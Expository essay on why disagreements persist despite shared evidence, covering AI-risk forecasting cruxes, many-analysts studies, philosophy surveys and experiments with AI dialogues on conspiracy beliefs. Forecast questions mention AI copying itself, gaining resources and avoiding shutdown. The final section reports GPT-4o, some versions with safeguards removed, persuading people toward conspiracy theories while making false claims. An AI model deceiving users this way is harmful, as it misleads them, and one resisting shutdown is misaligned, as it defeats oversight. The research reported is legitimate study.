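Blake and Yael are 22.7 points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they don't, it will shrink to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues put the average gap at 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. But that percentage comes from the logarithmic measure, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in ordinary points. Weighting the two possible gaps by the pair's combined probability that evaluators will find the abilities, 22.17%, gives about 21.67 points. Either way, the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks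 would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

### Why a crux closes so little

This result looks like a failure of imagination, but some of it follows from the rules of probability. Suppose Ann and Ben both think a crux has probability p. Ann's forecast is a now, and will be a₁ if the crux happens and a₀ if it doesn't. Ben's forecasts are b, b₁ and b₀. If both are consistent, each one's present forecast is already the average of the two later ones:

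a = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀

b = p × b₁ + (1 − p) × b₀

One sceptic discovered this rule during the project. When asked how likely they were to change their forecast in the next seven years, they said about 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low," the sceptic said, and immediately raised it from one in a hundred million to one in ten million.

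Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap between Ann and Ben:

a − b = p × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p) × (a₀ − b₀)

The size of a sum can't be larger than the sizes of its parts added together, so:

|a − b| ≤ p × |a₁ − b₁| + (1 − p) × |a₀ − b₀|

The left side is the gap now and the right side is the average gap later. So if two people agree on how likely a crux is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer, however much it matters to them. Suppose both give the crux a 50% chance. Ann is at 30% and would go to 40% or 20% depending on the answer, while Ben is at 2% and would go to 3% or 1%. The gap is 28 points now and will be either 37 or 19, which averages 28. If one answer would leave Ann with the higher estimate and the other would leave Ben with it, the average gap will be larger than the present one. The same rule holds for the institute's logarithmic measure.

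For the gap to narrow on average, Ann and Ben must therefore predict the crux differently. Say Ann gives it probability p and Ben gives it q. Ann expects no change in her own forecast, on average, but Ben expects her forecast to change by:

(q − p) × (a₁ − a₀)

The first bracket is how far apart their predictions are, and the second is how much the answer matters to Ann. If either is close to zero, Ben shouldn't expect her to change her estimate much. By this formula, Blake should expect the crux to lower Yael's estimate a little, by about 1.8 points, while Yael should expect it to raise Blake's by only about 0.004 points, which is practically no change.

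Another pair had a better crux. Flint, a sceptic, gave a 1% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Riley, who was concerned, gave a 55% chance. Riley's forecast of catastrophe would be 35% if METR found them and about 24% if it didn't. By the institute's measure, answering this question would close 23% of their disagreement.

### What would change each side's mind

Many of the proposed cruxes failed on one of the two brackets. The figures below are each group's median answers. The researchers took each median separately, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

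| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics, concerned | Sceptics' forecast of catastrophe if it does, if it doesn't | Concerned group's forecast if it does, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1%, 25% | 1.00%, 0.10% | 25%, 22.8% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5%, 5% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 2%, 23.8% |
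| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10%, 80% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 21%, 21% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3%, 20% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 6%, 32.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5%, 30% | 1.00%, 0.02% | 28%, 16.7% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20%, 10% | 0.12%, 0.10% | 20%, 23.8% |

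An alignment solution would greatly reassure the concerned group, but both groups gave it the same 5% chance. The groups made very different predictions about compulsory testing, but neither would change its forecast of catastrophe whatever happened.

The question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement between the groups. The sceptics would ignore the answer because they don't trust those researchers' reasoning. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if the researchers became less worried, but that probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the concerned group would become more worried. In the median pair, a gap of 30 points would grow to about 33.

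For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If someone whose judgment you trust has changed their mind, they have probably seen something that would convince you too, so this needn't mean that either group follows the crowd. But each group was waiting to hear evidence from its own experts, and would give much less weight to the other group's experts.

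Most of the other questions the sceptics found informative were about observable events, such as the appearance of new lethal technologies or developers having to shut down an AI system because it was seeking power. If evaluators found the abilities described in the METR question, the sceptics' estimate of the risk would rise about tenfold, but only to 1%. The concerned group gave more weight to progress in alignment research.

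Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. By their own estimates, doing so would hardly affect their disagreement, since the median sceptic would still put the risk at about 0.1% and the median concerned participant at around 20%. Such an achievement is therefore a poor crux, even though it would be surprising and could matter a great deal.

### The same total over a thousand years

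The sceptics and the concerned group agreed that AI would probably keep advancing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group's median was 88%.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI or its misuse making most people's lives miserable.

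| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics, median | Concerned group, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Based on the last row, the sceptics put the total risk at about 30% and the concerned group at about 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence for their third explanation, that the two sides disagree about the longer term, especially timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

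The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. AI might do most mental work well but keep failing at a few essential tasks, as self-driving cars have. Robots might improve much more slowly than software. Governments or companies might decide not to use powerful systems widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group.

The similar totals overstate how much the groups agreed. Two people might agree that a house by the sea will flood within a thousand years but disagree about whether to buy it because one of them expects the flood next winter. The groups also worried about different things. For the period to 2100, the median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable, for instance through mass surveillance, while the median concerned participant gave 2%. The concerned group gave a 12% chance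 that AI would deliberately cause extinction, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%.

The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. A collapse that left a few million survivors might not count, so the researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

The groups could disagree about what the same future event would show. One long-term question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and even the most optimistic sceptic gave it a lower chance than any of the concerned participants. This difference made the question a promising candidate for a crux, but ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said it would make them less worried,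 and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that powerful AI was dangerous, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. In terms of Bayes's rule, they disagreed about the likelihood ratio, and learning the answer would probably have moved their estimates of the risk further apart.

### Two ways to start counting

The fourth explanation is harder to test, but it fits a lot of what people wrote. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of sudden upheaval usually fail. The concerned group began from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both sides said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would keep living safely alongside something much cleverer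 than themselves.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that this affected how people did the arithmetic. The sceptics listed the things that had to go wrong and multiplied their probabilities, while the concerned group listed the things that had to go right. As an invented example, suppose five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose five things must all go right for humanity to survive, each with a 90% chance. Survival then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵), so the risk is 41%. Each step sounds reasonable in both lists, and the arithmetic is correct in both.

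The two people could compare their lists to look for the step where they really differ. But they would have to agree on which list describes the world, which is close to their original question.

Some of the gap may also come from how people account for what they don't know when they give a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others might. Someone who counts only the known star will say the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 6, while someone who counts every face that could have one might say 4 in 6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind, so a single probability isn't always the best way to express it. Some sceptics may have been reporting the risk that the evidence establishes, and some concerned participants the risk that it doesn't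 rule out, though nobody has tested this.

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's online summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One said the concerned group might trust such arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because past evidence favors the other side. On that view, the disagreement causes the difference in reasoning style, rather than the reverse.

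A third reader replied that this explains the long arguments but doesn't make them more reliable. In this reader's view, it counts against an argument if it can't persuade people whom the institute picked for their record of good predictions. The reader also thought the concerned participants had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history. The point about motives is fair, but the superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions about world events over the next two years or less. That record is weaker evidence of who can judge an unprecedented danger over most of a century.

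Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking the same people about other disputes in which theory and precedent support different conclusions. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this for future research.

### What people think would change their minds

The method depends on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there are signs that they don't. One question was about a disaster in which AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by another at least ten times as bad. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question, their median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened rose to 37%. When they spent an hour, it fell to 17%, so the same disasters now lowered their forecast instead of raising it. Individual answers on the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

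The concerned group also said that new AI policies would often make little difference to their forecasts. But during those same two months, three of them lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI. Like Owen in the café, they had been wrong about their own cruxes, but unlike him, they changed their views in response to the evidence.

People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI system that resists being switched off, a worried person may picture it fighting a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory result that only technically meets the definition. They would then give different answers even if they would react the same way to any particular event. When the institute published its results on the forum LessWrong, one reader found several of the definitions confusing and thought part of the METR question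 would be much harder for AI to satisfy than the rest.

With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of cruxes could also be due to chance. The researchers checked this by randomly drawing many new groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. The concerned group's top questions mostly stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. The small numbers matter less for the main result, because the groups' forecasts were so far apart. At the end of the project, even the most worried sceptic's forecast (2%) was lower than that of the least worried concerned participant (2.4%).

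### The first forecasts to come due

Some predictions from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
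|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. By Bayes's rule, the results are evidence for the specialists' view of how fast AI improves. But multiplying the four ratios would overstate that evidence, because all four results reflect the same faster progress.

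Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the specialists were further off. For example, the specialists expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend.

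The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately participants had predicted the near future so far and their estimates of the long-term risks, so these results don't help to settle the argument about AI risk. The analysis uses risk estimates from 2022, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters became more worried after AI progress surprised them.

The sceptics might reasonably not have changed their minds. A sceptic who thinks that AI will improve slowly should reconsider after an early gold medal, but one who thinks that killing everybody is extremely hard, or that people will react to warning signs in time, has learned little about either. In the 2023 project, both groups already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards.

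Most of the 2023 cruxes will have answers by 2030. By then METR or a similar group may have found AI systems with the abilities that the concerned participants feared, or seven years may have passed without them. The answers probably won't bring the sceptics most of the way to the concerned participants' view, because a person who puts a risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. The evidence could still be stronger than either side expected. Each group has written down its predictions and how it thinks it would react to the results, so it will be possible to check which predictions came true and whether people changed their minds as they said they would.

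## Experts who share the evidence and still disagree

The forecasters who argued about AI risk were waiting for evidence that didn't exist yet. Specialists in other fields often have the evidence already, sometimes in a single spreadsheet. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have given many teams the same data and the same question to test how much sharing evidence helps them agree.

### Red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team had the same records of 2,053 men who played in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues.

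The teams gave their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median answer was 1.31, which means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link.

Most of the teams were closer together than these figures suggest. Of the 29 estimates, 22 lie between 1.10 and 1.48. The team that reported 2.93 gave a range of uncertainty from 0.11 to 78.66, which rules out very little. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but only one result was statistically significant, because their methods gave different margins of error.

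The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, height or age, perhaps partly because the question has more than one meaning. Counting is enough to find out whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, but finding out whether referees treat them unfairly requires comparing players who behave alike, and so adjusting for anything that affects how often they foul. Two teams could therefore reach different numbers because they understood the question differently.

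Expertise explained little of the spread. Among the teams with the most statistical experience, 78% found a significant link, compared with 68% of the others, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. Analyses that other teams rated as suitable gave much the same results as those rated lower. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were not significantly related to their findings.

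The leaders also rated how likely they thought it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, on a scale from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely).

| When they answered | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Before they had the data | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| After they submitted a first analysis | −0.61 | 0.88 |
| When they submitted their final analysis | 0.61 | 1.20 |
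| After they discussed everyone's results | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Opinions differed most after the teams finished their own analyses, and least after they discussed everyone's. A leader whose team had found nothing could now see that most of the others had found something. That is a reason to reconsider, but it could also create pressure to agree with the majority. The study can't separate these effects because it had no comparison group that saw the results without discussing them. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a link but that its cause was unknown. Far fewer thought referee bias was the likely explanation.

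One part of the discussion concerned an argument that anyone could check. A team leader noticed that some teams might have found no significant link because they had adjusted for players' leagues and clubs. The data listed only each player's club at the time of collection, but included red cards from the start of his career, so the club was probably wrong for many players. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to repeat their analyses without them, then let each team choose which version to submit. Some still kept league or club in their final analysis.

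### Immigration and the welfare state

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues repeated the exercise with 73 teams and a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used surveys from 31 countries and produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter showed a significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest showed no significant change.

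Some teams drew separate conclusions for the number of immigrants in a country and for recent arrivals, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

To find out where the teams had diverged, the organisers recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use. These decisions explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise, attitudes and prior beliefs explained at most 1.2%.

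In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell argued that the results were less alarming than they looked. The surveys asked about six areas of policy, and the teams could measure immigration in several ways, so they were in effect testing several hypotheses. Most of the estimates were near zero, as in the earlier study whose data the teams had started from. Much of the variation came from within teams, since one team might submit dozens of estimates. Breznau and Rinke's *Reply to Engzell* (2023) put the between-team share of the variation at 11.2%. They pointed out that this was still enough for the teams to reach opposite conclusions, which are what most readers remember from a paper.

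Discussion had even less effect here than in the football study. The organisers randomly chose half the teams to discuss the question online before they began, and this explained hardly any of the variation. All the teams discussed the question after their main analyses. Once they had seen everyone's results, they could change their own, but none chose to. The only results that changed were ones the organisers had been unable to reproduce, because of coding mistakes or code that did not match the team's intended analysis.

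Others can check for a coding mistake, so the person who made it can hardly defend it, but no such check can settle a choice between two reasonable methods. The teams also had little reason to reconsider, since the organisers had promised everyone authorship of the paper whatever they found.

### The researchers' own politics

Breznau later changed his mind about one of these findings. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the same 1,253 estimates and concluded that researchers' views on immigration had affected them. Teams that wanted looser immigration laws tended to find that immigration raises support for social policies, while teams that wanted tougher laws tended to find that it lowers support. After adjustments, the typical difference between the two groups was about as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles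 of all estimates.

Borjas and Breznau explain the earlier result by how the 2022 analysis was set up. It looked for an effect of researchers' views while holding their choices of method constant, but those choices are how their views would affect the result. Similarly, if someone compared only cooks who added the same number of spoonfuls of salt, a love of salt would seem to have no effect on how salty their soup was. According to Borjas and Breznau, combinations of five choices of method account for about two thirds of the gap between the two kinds of team.

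The evidence for this isn't strong. Few teams wanted tougher laws, and the difference in average estimates was small, becoming large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but said that a coding error had in effect left out 80 estimates from four teams that did not fit the pattern. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusion.

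Researchers who study why experts reach different conclusions from the same data have also disagreed in this way, but their dispute is narrow. Both sides can get the same numbers from the same code, and they disagree about whether a few specific choices were mistakes.

### A hundred published claims

Organisers of such studies might choose messy questions to show how much analysts can differ. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, addressed this by starting with a random sample of published work. They took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the original data to at least five analysts, who worked independently.

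Of the 504 new analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. If every claim had been equally easy to confirm, five analysts who each agreed 74% of the time would all have agreed on only about 22 claims (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). The disagreements were therefore concentrated in claims whose results depended heavily on who analyzed them, while other claims held up under almost any reasonable analysis.

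The analysts' conclusions varied less than their estimates, only 34% of which were very close to the original. Results from experiments were more robust than those from observational studies, probably because analysts have fewer choices to make with experimental data. Again, analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to confirm the original result. The true spread may be larger, because the analysts had all read the original paper and may have followed its approach.

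The study doesn't show whether the analysts would have come closer if they had talked. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, 2024) gives some reason to think they would. Its 164 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same financial data, and their results varied less after rounds of feedback from reviewers. The teams also underestimated how much their results would differ. That could make disagreements worse, because people who expect all competent analysts to get the same answer will suspect that a colleague who gets a different one is incompetent. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found similar variety among analyses by language models, so replacing people with machines doesn't remove the problem.

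### What philosophers believe

Philosophers share their evidence more completely than almost anyone, because most of it consists of published arguments. They also seem to agree less than people in any other academic field. Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, reported a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers at leading departments. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), they reported a larger survey from 2020, with 1,785 respondents. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

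| Question | One answer, 2009 → 2020 | Another answer, 2009 → 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a God? | No: 73% → 67% | Yes: 15% → 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 56% → 52% | No: 27% → 32% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes: 56% → 62% | No: 28% → 26% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | Yes: 39% → 38% | No: 38% → 42% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine everything: 59% → 59% | Yes, but only if they don't: 14% → 19% |
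| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes: 31% → 39% | Take one box: 21% → 31% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. An extremely reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Between the surveys, both answers gained supporters as fewer philosophers remained undecided, but the two sides came no closer to agreement.

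On the other questions, the figures moved by a few points over eleven years of argument, and not consistently towards the majority's view. Even these shifts may not mean that philosophers changed their minds, because the 2020 survey invited a broader range of philosophers and let them endorse more than one answer.

Specialists also disagree with colleagues outside their specialty. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about 72% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 15% of all respondents. Philosophers of religion presumably know the arguments about God best, so the arguments for God's existence might be stronger than other philosophers think. But people who already believe in God are also more likely to choose that specialty, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

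### Why the arguments don't compel agreement

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions in their field far less than scientists have in theirs. Mathematical proofs and scientific experiments can force a reluctant person to agree, but philosophers mostly have arguments, and a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can nearly always reject one of its premises and accept the consequences.

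One argument about charity has two premises: it is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save your shoes, and how far away a child is makes no moral difference. The conclusion is that it is wrong to buy new shoes when the money could save a child abroad. Suppose a woman starts out 95% sure that buying the shoes is fine, but gives each premise a probability of 90% when she hears them separately. If the conclusion follows from the premises, she should give it at least 80%, because there is at most a 20% chance that either premise is false.

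She now has to change something, but logic alone doesn't determine what. She could accept the conclusion and give away her shoe money. She could also decide that distance matters after all, and lower her confidence in the premise that it doesn't from 90% to 15% or less. Either change would make her views consistent again. Another listener might hear the same argument and choose differently, and neither would have made a mistake in reasoning.

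A mathematician can't do this, because the premises of a proof are axioms or results that everyone already accepts. A scientist sometimes can, as the consciousness researchers did when they blamed a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption. But a scientist's new assumption often makes predictions that others can test, while the woman's new view about distance predicts nothing observable.

On this account, arguments are still useful. The woman has learned that she can't keep all three of her opinions. Chalmers thinks philosophers often end up with a more sophisticated disagreement, in which each side knows what its position commits it to.

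Stoljar (2017), in *Philosophical Progress*, replies that this view is too pessimistic because it confuses topics with questions. Philosophers have argued about mind and body for centuries, but not about the same question. Descartes asked how the mind could fit into the physical world as he understood it, and nobody now shares his physics. When philosophers settle a question, they move on to a new one that often has the same name, so they seem to have made no progress.

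The surveys can't refute Stoljar's reply, because they cover only eleven years and subjects on which philosophers were known to be divided, so any settled question would have been left out. Still, the reply is more reassuring to historians than to someone who wants to know whether the mind is physical. Two people can read everything written so far on that question and reasonably expect to go on disagreeing.

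### Psychologists before and after a replication

Large replications give scientists new evidence that is much harder to dismiss than a philosophical premise. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues (2021) tested whether that evidence changes minds. They asked research psychologists how large they thought certain published effects were, and how confident they were, before and after the results of four large replication projects came out. The psychologists also predicted how much particular results would change their views.

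The psychologists changed their estimates in the direction of the new results, and by about as much as they had predicted. Unlike the psychologists, the concerned group in the AI-risk project misjudged how they would react to new policies. The psychologists also showed no sign of becoming more critical of a replication when its result went against them.

But they moved less than they should have according to the researchers' Bayesian model, which gives each source of evidence a weight that depends on its precision. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, or of the standard deviation for a prior belief:

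new estimate = (old estimate × its precision + new result × its precision) ÷ total precision

Suppose a psychologist thinks an effect is 0.40, give or take 0.20, and a large replication finds 0.05, give or take 0.05. The old estimate has a precision of 25 and the replication has a precision of 400, so the new estimate should be (0.40 × 25 + 0.05 × 400) ÷ 425, or about 0.07. A psychologist who moves only to 0.20 has halved the estimate, but has still treated the replication as if it had about a twelfth of its actual participants.

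This might be stubbornness, but it might also be reasonable doubt, since the model assumes that people trust the replication. A psychologist who suspects the replication used a poor translation of the original questionnaire should give its results less weight.

Personal investment in an effect did not seem to make people less willing to update. However, few respondents had much of a stake in these findings, so the study could easily have missed this reluctance. It is easier to lower your estimate of someone else's effect than of one you built your career on. The opponents in adversarial collaborations had more to lose, and only about a third of them clearly reported changing their views. McDiarmid and colleagues have therefore shown that the bystanders in a field respond to evidence, as Kahneman expected, but they provide much less evidence about the people who lead it.

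### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because anyone persuades those opponents. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim. It compared what happened in the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with what happened in similar specialties whose leaders were still alive.

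After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the scientist's specialty, while other scientists published about 8% more on average. Many of these other scientists were new to the specialty, so the increase did not come only from the leader's established rivals. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

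Outsiders had more likely stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant leader than because leaders were rejecting their papers and grant applications. Few leaders held a post that would have let them block outsiders this way, such as editing a journal or sitting on a funding panel. After a leader died, fewer outsiders entered specialties that were especially close-knit or where the leader's collaborators controlled journals and funding.

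This supports Planck in one respect, since a field can change direction when a leading figure dies. It does not show that the leader had been wrong or had refused to accept a better argument. The study used counts of papers and citations, which do not record what anyone believed. A collaborator who stopped publishing in the specialty might have lost a laboratory but kept the same views. The newcomers may never have disagreed with the leader, and may just have had different questions.

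Planck's claim is more directly that older scientists resist new ideas, and the evidence for that is weaker. In *Planck's Principle*, Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) studied when British scientists accepted that species evolve, after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Younger scientists tended to accept it sooner, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Many scientists who had built their careers before Darwin's book came to accept evolution.

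## Conversations in which an AI system argues or mediates

Researchers have recently tested how much a few minutes of conversation with a language model can change someone's mind. The best-known of these experiments recruited people who believed in conspiracy theories, a group with a reputation for ignoring evidence.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned those who rated it at least 50 to discuss either that theory or an unrelated subject with the model.

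People can believe the same theory for different reasons. One person may think the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel, and another because a third tower fell that no plane had hit. A leaflet about steel would do little to persuade the second person. The model therefore received each participant's reasons and rating before the conversation, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The participant and the model then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes.

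Participants' belief in their theory fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and two months, and found no detectable return to the old beliefs. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but the average effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original ratings. People who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world changed less, by about 6 points.

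A professional fact-checker also assessed claims the model had made and rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

### A data error and some replications

In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the paper's public dataset contained extra rows because of a code-merging mistake, and that the researchers' analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them. In September the researchers released corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the summary still reports a fall in conspiracy beliefs of about 20% that lasted two months. The figures above come from the original version, so they may be slightly off.

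Other experiments make it unlikely that the result was an accident of the data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested 1,224 people and found that belief in such theories fell. Participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably.

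The method also works on theories that have only just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. People who talked to the AI gave up more of their belief than people who read a fact sheet or discussed something else. The effect was smaller than in the original experiments, perhaps because there was less evidence to cite so soon after the event.

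### Removing one ingredient at a time

The conversations might have worked because of the evidence, because people defer to a machine that seems neutral, or because they respond to a patient and friendly listener. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to see which ones the effect depended on.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
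|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI informed people instead of trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Some of the remaining 3.8-point drop may be regression to the mean, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that talked about subjects such as cats and dogs.

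In that later experiment, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message that answered the participant's reasons lowered it by 11.8. After allowing for the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the back-and-forth seems to add little.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a separate test of deference to machines, with 955 people. Belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the paper also suggests that the content matters more than the source. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still large among those who trusted it less.

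These experiments could easily have missed smaller influences. Each comparison in the table could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect. A friendly tone, for example, might contribute three points without being detected.

In 91% of the conversations where it couldn't use evidence, the AI used its first message to ask participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the 2001 attacks. The test therefore compared evidence with an appeal to sympathy, and that appeal may have irritated some people.

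In every variation, the AI's messages addressed the participant's own theory, so the experiments don't show how well a good general leaflet would have worked. The results for the fact sheet about the attempt on Trump's life are some evidence that a leaflet would have worked less well.

Supplying facts is one approach that works. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes another, in which a chatbot prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory, and their conviction also weakened. This is consistent with the results in the table, because asking people how they know something is a way of reasoning with them.

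### The same method in the service of a falsehood

If people respond to evidence they can't check, a dishonest AI could use the same method to spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it.

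| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
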